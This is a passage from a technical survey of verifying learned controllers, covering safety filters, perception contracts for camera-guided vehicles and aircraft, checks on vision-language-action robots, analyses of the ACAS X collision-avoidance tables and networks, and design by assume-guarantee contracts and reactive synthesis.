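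A safe action must exist in every state the supervisor allows. A car can brake to a standstill, but an aircraft needs a backup that keeps it flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system flown on fighter aircraft, whose backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Separate limits can also conflict. Suppose an aircraft must fly at 50 m/s or more to avoid stalling, and a filter limits its approach speed to αd, where d is the distance to the obstacle and α = 1 s⁻¹. The aircraft can't satisfy both limits while flying straight at an obstacle less than 50 m away, so the filter has to make it turn before then.

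Muraccioli and colleagues found such conflicts in about 5% of cases with one version of the filter and 11% with the other when the simulated H1 walked over uneven ground. They tried two fallbacks, damping the joints and temporarily returning control to the network with torque limits. Neither fallback preserves the original guarantee, and the robot stayed upright for about the same time with both.

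Zhang and colleagues designed their filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm when no safe one exists. When they pushed the simulated G1 at the start of each run, 85% of runs were safe with the filter, compared with 22% without one, but the reward fell by about a third. The robot often fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. That may be the right choice near a person, although the test did not measure injuries or impact force.

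A filter can also have no effect when its barrier is learned from data. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a learned filter worked for a pole on a cart but never enforced the speed limit on two simulated running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah. The allowance for model error was so large that any action satisfied the filter's constraint.

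### When the filter and the controller work against each other

A filter can keep a machine safe but prevent it from completing its task. Suppose a robot's goal lies behind a wide wall and its controller always commands a velocity straight towards the goal. The filter reduces that velocity as the robot nears the wall, until the robot stops in front of it. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists such false resting points among the side effects of filters, along with endless cycles and runs that drift away without limit, all of which can occur even when the original controller is stable.

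Their remedy adjusts the controller and the filter together, using simulated runs to find settings that make the system reach the goal more reliably. At every step, the controller must remain stable without the filter. In obstacle-avoidance tests, the method removed false resting points that had attracted nearby runs, and the safe set remained invariant. The remedy covers only linear plants with linear controllers, so a neural network controller would need a different method.

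Abrupt overrides are another problem. A filter that intervenes only at the last moment must make large corrections, while a barrier filter starts earlier and corrects gradually. In tests on a simulated car steered by a learned controller, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) found that a smoothly trained barrier filter made corrections 45% smaller than those of the corresponding last-moment filter.

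### Training with the filter in place

A controller trained without a safety filter is not trained to avoid actions that trigger one. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that adding a filter after training often reduces performance and robustness. They trained controllers with the filter active and tested several ways of doing so in simulation and on a small Crazyflie drone.

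Oh and colleagues prove that filtering need not reduce long-run performance. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves all other actions unchanged. An action is unsafe if taking it would make it impossible to rule out a later violation. The filtered machine therefore offers the same choices as the original machine with its unsafe actions removed, so the best strategy earns the same reward in both. The theorem also requires that training start from safe states and that the same filter stay in place afterwards.

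Few practical filters are perfect in this sense. The barrier filter with α = 1 blocks many safe speeds, so the theorem does not apply to it, and the car would perform worse on a task that requires fast driving near walls. In the experiments with the simulated car, the filters were only approximate, but controllers trained with them still matched or exceeded the reward of controllers trained without a filter.

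On a similar driving task, Zhang and colleagues' controller earned an average reward of 19.2 when trained through their filter. When the filter did not affect training and was only applied to the controller's output, the reward was 9.0 and safety fell from 100% to 98.4%.

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the filter after training, which would save computing time and avoid the filter's dependence on noisy measurements. They trained controllers to steer a point past obstacles and tested each on 1,000 random obstacle layouts.

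| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety term in the reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

After the filter was removed, the controller trained with only the filter did worse than one trained without it, probably because it had learned to rely on the corrections. Adding a penalty for unsafe requests fixed most of this problem. But the penalty alone did nearly as well, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points over 1,000 layouts could easily be chance. The difference grew to about 4 points when random disturbances were added to the motion. Without a filter, even the best controller failed in 7.3% of layouts, compared with 1% when the filter stayed on.

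## Controllers that act on images or language

The methods described so far assume that the controller receives the state itself, such as a distance, a speed or an angle. Many machines have only a camera. An image depends on the state x, but also on the environment e, which includes the weather, the time of day and the colour of the car ahead. The closed loop becomes

x⁺ = f(x, g(P(x, e))),

where P is the camera and g the controller. Engineers have equations for f and the weights of g, but nobody has an equation for P.

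It is also unclear what to prove about g. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image with a car 5 metres ahead. No formula defines that set of images, or the set of images that contain a pedestrian. The requirement for the whole machine is usually much clearer. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is hard to define a lane by the brightness of pixels, but staying in the lane is just a limit on the car's position.

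Checking that a network tolerates small changes in each pixel avoids having to define which images a camera can produce, but it covers the wrong changes. If a camera moves slightly, pixels at the edge of an object can turn from black to white although the scene is the same. A pixel limit loose enough to allow this would also allow noise that no camera produces. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, therefore describe such changes geometrically, which gives a map from states to images that a verifier can bound. But geometry doesn't describe rain, glare or an unfamiliar type of vehicle.

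### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates images. In their test case, an aircraft taxis down a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. Even an image this small gives the network 128 inputs, too many for a verifier to split each input's range into smaller pieces.

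The team trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They trained a second network to distinguish generated images from the simulator's, and trained the generator to produce images that the second network would misclassify. The generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers, which account for differences between images with the same p and θ, such as where the centreline's dashes fall. Joining the generator to the controller produces one network with four inputs, which an ordinary verifier can handle.

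Katz and her co-authors then divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. They started with every position on the runway and every heading error up to 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the reachable set shrank to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing, so the region is an invariant. For some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, they could not rule out that it would leave the runway before reaching that region.

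The proof covers every image the generator can produce. Measurements are needed to find out whether a real camera produces other images. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one, but all the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced faulty images near the ends. This is reasonable, but it changes which images the guarantee covers.

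Cai and colleagues tightened the analysis by putting the aircraft's equations into the same network as the generator and controller, and by analysing several steps at once. This keeps the connection between state and action, which also improved the analysis of the cart. The earlier method's final reachable set was 2.75 times as large.

They also studied a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle using 32-by-32-pixel images. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s, and a grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled every cell of the greyscale version and most of the colour version.

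| Images | Team | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failing run | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Much of the improvement came from working backwards from a crash to compute which states can lead to one, then showing that the car is not in any of those states. This settled 3,774 of the greyscale cells.

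The car's limited braking accounts for most of the failure rate, which is over a third. Under full braking, the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. In about 32% of the starting area, it is too close to stop whatever its controller does.

For the colour images, the team used a generator whose extra inputs represent physical quantities such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions. The extra inputs of the earlier generators had no direct physical meaning. The team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. It had also replaced the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention (the mechanism behind language models), with a simpler one. In tests limited to 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the simpler network's distance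 estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for the attention network, so an engineer who wants a proof today may have to accept a less accurate network.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. All their images came from a simulator, as did those of the aircraft.

### Perception contracts

Another approach leaves images out of the safety proof. A perception contract M gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of estimates that the perception network may return. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two properties:

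- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the machine meets its specification whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

If both hold, the machine is safe. Correctness involves no images, so an engineer can prove it with the earlier methods. For the cart, suppose the controller receives x + ε instead of x, where ε is the estimation error. The next position is

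x − 0.5(x + ε) = 0.5x − 0.5ε.

If |x| ≤ 1 and |ε| ≤ 1, this position is at most 1 from the middle. An estimator that meets the contract "the error is at most 1" therefore keeps the cart safe forever, even if it estimates that a cart at the edge of the track is in the middle.

Conformance is the difficult part because it concerns real images. Hsieh and colleagues worked out which estimates would keep a car in its lane, then compared them with the output of LaneNet, a lane-detection network. Over 90% of the outputs matched in some conditions, but the match was poor in parts of the state space.

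Li and colleagues applied contracts to a simulated camera-guided aircraft landing that starts 2.3 kilometres away. Their algorithm learns a contract from sampled images and computes the reachable set under it. If that set leaves the safe approach corridor, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes the lighting conditions that give the worst estimates and tries again. After 12 rounds, it found a range of lighting for which the landing was provably safe under the contract. It excluded some conditions with ordinary daylight and a low sun because glare hid the runway markings.

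The contract contained 92.4% of the network's estimates, but the safety theorem requires 100%. In 30 simulated landings under the accepted lighting, about 410 of 30,000 estimates broke the contract, or around 14 per landing. All 30 landings were safe, although one left the computed reachable set. From 30 safe landings, one can only conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%. The contract was more useful for finding dangerous lighting, since eight of ten landings failed under the conditions that the algorithm had removed. A second case study, on a racing drone, had a similar pattern. Its contract contained only 72.4% of the sampled estimates, and none of 20 runs failed inside the accepted conditions, while 19 of 20 failed outside them.

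A contract can also correct the network's estimates during use. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the contract in reverse to find which true states could have produced the current estimate. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of them. For example, if the camera-based estimate of the distance to the car ahead is 30 metres, but the true distance could be anywhere from 24 to 33 metres, the controller assumes 24.

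They tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirement. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them (73%) and increased task completion time by only 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to breaches of conformance, in which the set of possible states they had learned from data left out the true one.

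### TaxiNet and measured error probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues counted perception errors instead of bounding them in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They sorted positions into five ranges and headings into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and recorded how often it confused one range with another. When the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet's heading estimate was correct 67.5% of the time, but it indicated a turn to one side 30.4% of the time and to the other 2.1%.

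These frequencies replace both the camera and the network in the model. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random, the controller picks an action and the aircraft moves to a new range. The program PRISM then computes the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. This took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. The calculation proves a result about the model, but the model's frequencies are themselves estimates. Another program, which accounted for this uncertainty with confidence intervals, could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

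The team also added a check that rejects an image if the network's internal values match patterns associated with errors. About 82% of images passed, and the heading estimates were correct for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and after ten in a row it stops the aircraft or hands over to a fail-safe. The model treats rejections as independent, so the chance of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million.

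This independence is doubtful, since a low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. If the errors were independent, the chance of three wrong heading estimates in a row while the aircraft heads straight would be 0.325³, or 3.4%. If an error always lasted for three images, the chance would be 32.5%, and the aircraft would have much longer to drift.

The frequencies also depend on the lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate counts for bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was centred and heading straight, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and mistook 44 for a turn to one particular side. It classified 499 dark images correctly and made the same mistake on 621. A safety probability calculated from the bright images would therefore be of little use at dusk.

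### Error bounds that depend on the state

Conformal prediction can turn recorded errors into bounds for a reachability tool. A separate bound for each moment of a run is often loose, because errors tend to depend on where the machine is. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, instead give each region of the state space its own bound:

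1. Record runs of the machine and compare each estimate with the true state.
2. Search for a division into regions, and divide the allowed 5% chance of failure among them.
3. Use separate runs to calculate an error bound ηᵢ for each region i.
4. Compute the reachable set, letting the estimate differ from the truth by up to ηᵢ whenever the state is in region i.

Because the regions' allowances add up to 5%, the chance that any of the bounds fails during a run is at most 5%. Using more regions makes the bounds fit the errors more closely but requires more data.

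One test was mountain car, a standard task where a car with a weak engine must roll back and forth to build up speed to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The team simulated 4,000 runs, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The reachable sets were considerably smaller than with time-based bounds, in both this test and one with a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner.

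If the errors stay within the bounds, the reachability computation proves that the machine stays within the computed sets. Based on the recorded runs, the errors in a new run drawn from the same conditions will stay within the bounds with 95% probability.

### Robots that follow instructions in words

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually build one by extending a model already trained on images and text (*Your Model Already Knows*, 2026). OpenVLA, a well-known example, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. Researchers have therefore focused on checking the model's output before it reaches the motors.

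*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes checks that work at two speeds. AEGIS, the safety layer from *VLSA* (2025), is a barrier filter in the fast control loop that keeps the robot clear of obstacles. RoboGuard works more slowly, on the robot's reasoning. It uses a language model to translate safety rules from ordinary language into temporal logic, so a program can check plans against them. A rule such as "never block the fire exit" might become "always, the distance to the exit is at least 2 metres".

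*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses reachable sets to check robots controlled by a language model. It criticises earlier work on such robots for relying on testing or validation after the fact.

If a safety filter constrains only the gripper, the robot's elbow can still hit someone. *VLPSA* (2026) therefore aims for full-body safety, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers several links of the arm as well as moving hazards. Moving hazards require extra margin, since a hand travelling at 1 m/s moves 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

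Such a filter's guarantee covers the filtered motion, not the model's understanding of the scene. A robot asked for a glass of water could deliver bleach without colliding with anything. Some filters add constraints based on what objects are, such as keeping a full cup from passing over a laptop, but the system must first recognise both objects. Similarly, if RoboGuard's language model mistranslates a rule, a sound check will enforce the wrong rule.

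Even simple collision avoidance depends on perception. A filter's margin can allow for errors in the estimated position of a person's hand, but only if the engineer knows how large those errors can be. That limit is a perception contract and needs the same kind of evidence as the one for the landing aircraft. A margin does not help if the vision system fails to detect the hand.

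## One aircraft collision-avoidance system examined by several methods

Researchers have applied logical proof, exhaustive testing, network verification and reachability analysis to ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. Their findings range from "safe for unbounded time" to billions of counterexamples. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies examined different versions of the system, made different assumptions about the pilot and counted different events as failures.

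### From a table to neural networks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the older system that large passenger aircraft must carry. The aircraft with ACAS X is called the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. The main version of ACAS X gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". If the pilot doesn't need to act, it reports "clear of conflict".

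The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 feet (about 150 m) apart horizontally and less than 100 feet (30 m) apart vertically.

The designers of TCAS derived its rules from the geometry of flight paths. ACAS X instead relies on optimisation (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). Its developers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each aircraft may climb, descend or turn with given probabilities. They assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to each advisory, because pilots will not accept a system that constantly interrupts them. A program calculates the expected score of every advisory in every state on a grid and stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring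 entries and picks the advisory with the best score.

Researchers later trained neural networks to imitate such tables, since a network takes up far less memory. One set advises turns and imitates a table for ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft. Another set, VerticalCAS, advises climbs and descents. Both are research versions, so a collision found in one of these networks is not evidence of a fault in the FAA's own table-based system, and a proof about a network does not cover that system.

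### A proved envelope for vertical advice

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) took the first step in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* by finding the positions and speeds from which each advisory is safe. They considered encounters in which both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course and the intruder's vertical speed is constant, and they assumed that ACAS X knows every position and speed exactly. In their simplest model, the pilot obeys immediately, and every advisory must be safe even if the pilot follows it forever.

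Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and the ownship's pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 ft/s. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of g, or 8.05 ft/s². The aircraft reaches 25 ft/s within 3.1 seconds, after climbing 39 feet. From then on, its total climb after t seconds is at least

25t − 39 feet.

This passes 100 feet after about 5.55 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the intruder needs longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally. At a closing speed of 800 ft/s, the intruder must start at least 4,940 feet away. The team's fuller models allow the pilot to react late and accelerate up or down in the meantime, which makes the safe region smaller.

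The team used KeYmaera X to prove that if every new advisory passes this kind of test, no near mid-air collision occurs in the model, however often the advice changes. The proof uses a formula that refers to all future times, but checking the table quickly requires one that refers only to the current state. Quantifier elimination was too slow to derive the second formula from the first, so the team derived it by hand and proved the two equivalent.

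The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that generates the explicit formula automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows that once the two formulas are known to be equivalent, the safety theorem carries over easily from one to the other.

### Testing the table against the envelope

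The table is too large to verify case by case. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that checking it directly would involve at least half a trillion cases. It also extends the proved regions to an intruder whose pilot makes independent decisions, perhaps out of confusion.

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues compared a development version of the table, called run 13, with the proved regions at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition and another available advisory passed it. They found 15.6 billion counterexamples (2.4% of the grid) for a pilot who reacts at once and 15.2 billion (2.3%) for one who takes 3 seconds to react. These counts exclude states in which every advisory fails, so the rest of the grid is not all safe.

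A state counts as a counterexample to the table only if some advisory would have worked there. A slower pilot leaves fewer such states and therefore produces fewer counterexamples.

The percentages may also understate the problem. In 2016, Jeannin and colleagues again found about 15 billion counterexamples, but they write that this comparison covered only the roughly 196 billion points where the previous advice was "clear of conflict". The counterexamples make up nearly 8% of those points.

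In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 50 ft/s and the intruder, 1,200 feet above it, is descending at the same speed. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft/s. If neither pilot does anything, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart horizontally, and the ownship is about 1,000 feet above the intruder when they pass. But the table advises "do not climb". The ownship levels off after climbing another 155 feet, and the intruder's descent brings it within 67 feet of the ownship's altitude as they pass. The team traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

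Most of the 15 billion counterexamples are less alarming than this one. ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary, whereas the first safety condition requires each advisory to be safe forever. In 2016, the team therefore proved a second set of regions, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still correct it. With these regions, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million across 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. Not all of these are dangerous, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

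Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The comparison covers only the grid points, and interpolation can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a cell even if it is not the best at any corner. It also leaves out sensor errors and the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the aircraft is near the ground.

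The counts for run 13 do not describe run 15, the final version, which the FAA adopted. *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* presents the proved safety condition that Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues used to evaluate run 15 independently. The condition covers sequences of vertical manoeuvres, so it can also allow for later corrections.

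*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) examined the same system to see whether formal probabilistic methods could add to the results of simulation. These methods calculate how likely a bad outcome is under assumed probabilities of pilot and intruder behaviour. A table could make bad outcomes unlikely and still have many counterexamples in Jeannin's comparison, which counts a rare manoeuvre as much as a common one.

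### What the ACAS Xu proofs established

Guy Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, puts the number of safety-related properties they verified at about 50. One such property is that the network should not raise an alert if the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship.

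These are open-loop properties, and the example above prevents needless alerts, not collisions. Even a property that directly concerns danger can fail to prevent a collision. A network could satisfy "always advise a turn when an intruder is close ahead" by advising left and right turns in alternate seconds, but the aircraft would fly almost straight on. Genin and colleagues name the cumulative effect of many decisions as one of the main difficulties in verifying such a system.

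Researchers who later analysed the ACAS Xu networks in closed loop found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight. This does not contradict the Reluplex results, which did not include a proof that the aircraft would stay apart.

### Vertical networks over unbounded time

Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and others built the VerticalCAS networks and studied how they behave in an encounter. According to Teuber and colleagues, this work proved safety in some special cases and disproved it in others. These results leave open whether the networks are safe in the remaining states.

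Teuber and his co-authors aimed to cover a whole class of encounters with VerSAILLE, their method for checking a network against a proved envelope. They used the simplest envelope from Jeannin's team, which assumes that the pilot obeys at once. They considered intruders flying level up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship, ownship vertical speeds up to 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. They left out "clear of conflict" advice.

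Each network has six layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which network chooses the next one.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Unsafe regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | – | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | – | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
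| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one unsafe case, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute when the network reverses the instruction to a descent at the same rate. A near mid-air collision occurs six seconds later.

The number of regions does not measure how much of the state space is unsafe, because 49,428 small regions could cover less space than 5,259 large ones. Some of the unsafe advice may also be correctable, since this envelope requires each advisory to be safe forever. Allowing a correction removed most of the table's counterexamples, but the regions in this analysis were counted without allowing corrections.

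The two positive verdicts do not show that an encounter that begins with "do not climb" will end safely. If the "do not climb" network advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, that advice is safe to follow, but a second later the network for that descent advisory takes over, and it is one of the unsafe ones. The proofs also assume that the intruder flies level. A partial search that let the intruder climb or descend found counterexamples for both of the networks that had been proved safe.

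The "do not climb" proof needed Mosaic's exact check because straight-line approximations alone left false alarms. This helps explain why an earlier analysis of the networks, which relied on hand-made approximations, had not settled the case. Teuber and colleagues conclude that those approximations could not have proved it.

### Ten seconds and two kinds of pilot

The 2026 reachability competition used a smaller set of VerticalCAS networks, with five layers of 20 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues describe an encounter in which the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below a descending ownship, with 25 seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. The previous advice is "clear of conflict". The altitude difference must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps.

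After most advisories, the model allows the pilot three accelerations. Some tools can't easily follow three choices at every step, so the teams used two simplified pilots. One always picks the middle acceleration, and the other always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

| Initial descent | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
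| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same verdict in all eight cases. JuliaReach was run on only the four cases with the middle response, and its verdicts matched theirs. Every run took less than 0.4 seconds.

A hand calculation shows why the pilot matters at 22.5 ft/s. Suppose the intruder starts 129 feet below and the network immediately advises "do not descend". The pilot may accelerate upward at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3.

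| | Start | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (7g/24) | 129 ft | 111.2 ft | 102.8 ft | 103.8 ft |
| Worst (g/4) | 129 ft | 110.5 ft | 100.1 ft | 97.7 ft |

The two accelerations differ by only g/24, but the verdict depends on which one the pilot uses. Neither simplified pilot covers every sequence of choices that the benchmark allows, so even "proved" in both columns establishes less than the original specification requires.

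### One encounter, two verdicts

The benchmark checks only altitude and stops before the dangerous part of the encounter. After three seconds, the aircraft are still 22 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and after ten seconds they are 15 seconds from it. A violation is therefore not a near mid-air collision, and a "proved" verdict does not show that the aircraft will pass each other safely.

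The two definitions of failure give opposite results for the hardest start in the table, a descent at 28.5 ft/s. If the pilot receives and obeys "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", with an upward acceleration of g/4, the ownship sinks another 50 feet before it starts to climb. The altitude difference shrinks from 129 to 79 feet, which violates the competition's specification. But when the aircraft lose horizontal separation, 25 seconds after the start, the ownship is 576 feet above the intruder. Jeannin's safety condition accepts this advice because the aircraft are never close horizontally and vertically at the same time.

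The competition's results cannot confirm or refute those of Teuber and colleagues either. The networks differ in size, and the competition begins with the network for "clear of conflict", which is not among the eight that Teuber's team analysed. A direct comparison would need the same networks, the same starting states and a specification that includes horizontal distance.

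## Designing systems so that they can be verified

Most of the researchers who analysed ACAS X started from a table or a network that somebody else had built, and many of them found faults. Engineers can also use the mathematics earlier, while they are still choosing the sensors, the computer and the training method. They can calculate the accuracy they need from a sensor before buying it, use an algorithm to derive a controller from its specification, or train a network so that its behaviour is easy to bound. Some researchers want to go much further and have AI systems write the model, the controller and the proof.

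### Contracts between components

Different teams, and often different companies, build the parts of a machine. An assume-guarantee contract for one part consists of an assumption A, which the part's builder may rely on, and a guarantee G, which everyone else may rely on. The part meets its contract if G holds whenever A holds.

Suppose the braking car measures its distance to the obstacle with a radar. The contracts could be:

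| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | The car's speed is at most 30 m/s | The measured distance is within 1 m of the true distance |
| Controller | The measured distance is within 1 m of the true distance | The car never hits the obstacle, and its speed stays at or below 30 m/s |

At 20 m/s, with a decision every 0.1 seconds, the braking rule lets the car accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 36.01 m away. Because the radar can be off by up to 1 m, the controller must wait for a reading of at least 37.01 m. The designer can prove that this is safe without knowing anything else about the radar. The proof still holds if the supplier later delivers a radar that is accurate to 0.5 m. With a radar that can be off by 2 m, however, the car might accelerate at a true distance of 35.01 m, and 0.1 seconds later it would be 1 m short of the distance it needs to stop.

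Each of these contracts assumes what the other guarantees, and such circular reasoning can be invalid. For example, if two people each promise to pay a bill provided that the other pays, both keep their promise when neither pays. The argument about the car is valid because each guarantee relies only on what has already happened. The car starts below 30 m/s, so the first reading is accurate. The controller's first action then keeps the car safe and below 30 m/s until the next decision, so the next reading is accurate too, and so on by induction.

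Contracts are most useful before the parts exist. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s should be free to accelerate whenever the obstacle is at least 38.5 m away, because drivers would find a stricter limit annoying. Let D be the distance in metres that the braking rule requires and e the radar's largest error. At 38.5 m, the reading could be as low as 38.5 − e, and the controller can allow acceleration only if the reading is at least D + e. The radar's error must therefore be at most (38.5 − D)/2.

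| Time between decisions | Distance required by the braking rule | Largest allowed radar error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 34.67 m | 1.91 m |
| 0.10 s | 36.01 m | 1.24 m |
| 0.15 s | 37.36 m | 0.56 m |
| 0.20 s | 38.72 m | no radar is good enough |

The designer can now choose between a fast computer with a cheap radar and a slower computer with a better one. With 0.2 seconds between decisions, the system would not meet the requirement even with a perfect radar. It is much better to work this out with a page of algebra before building a prototype.

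The perception contracts for camera-guided aircraft work the same way, as do the certificates for robots in formation, which limit each robot's behaviour in terms of its neighbours' behaviour. But a contract covers only the interactions people anticipated. For example, if hard braking lowers the voltage that powers the radar, the readings may get worse just when they matter most, and neither contract above includes voltage.

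### Principles for verified AI

In 2016, Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed design principles for verifiable AI systems. They advised engineers to specify what the whole machine must do, then derive the requirements for the network from that specification. Engineers can use a requirement such as "the car does not hit anyone" to work out which detection errors matter, since missing a pedestrian 200 m away may be harmless.

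They advise working out which assumptions about the environment the proof needs, then monitoring those assumptions while the machine runs. In the example above, the speed limit in the radar's contract is easy to monitor. For the learned parts, they recommend replacing the network in the proof with a simpler description, such as an error bound. They also call for verification tools that work with probabilities and degrees of satisfaction as well as yes-or-no answers, partly because such tools can generate useful training data. Finally, they recommend building as much as possible by methods that make the result correct from the start, and adding runtime assurance for whatever remains uncertain.

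### Deriving a controller from its specification

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes the specification in temporal logic. An algorithm then either produces a controller that satisfies the specification or shows that no such controller exists.

Suppose a delivery robot has to keep carrying parcels back and forth across a narrow bridge, which it shares with forklifts. A traffic light turns green when the bridge is free. Crossing takes two time steps, and the light has to be green during both. In temporal logic, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇p means that p happens again and again, forever. The robot needs to satisfy

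□(on the bridge → green) and □◇(at the west end) and □◇(at the east end).

No controller can do this if the light stays red forever, so the engineer has to make assumptions about the light. The natural ones are that it is green infinitely often (□◇green) and that every green phase lasts at least two steps.

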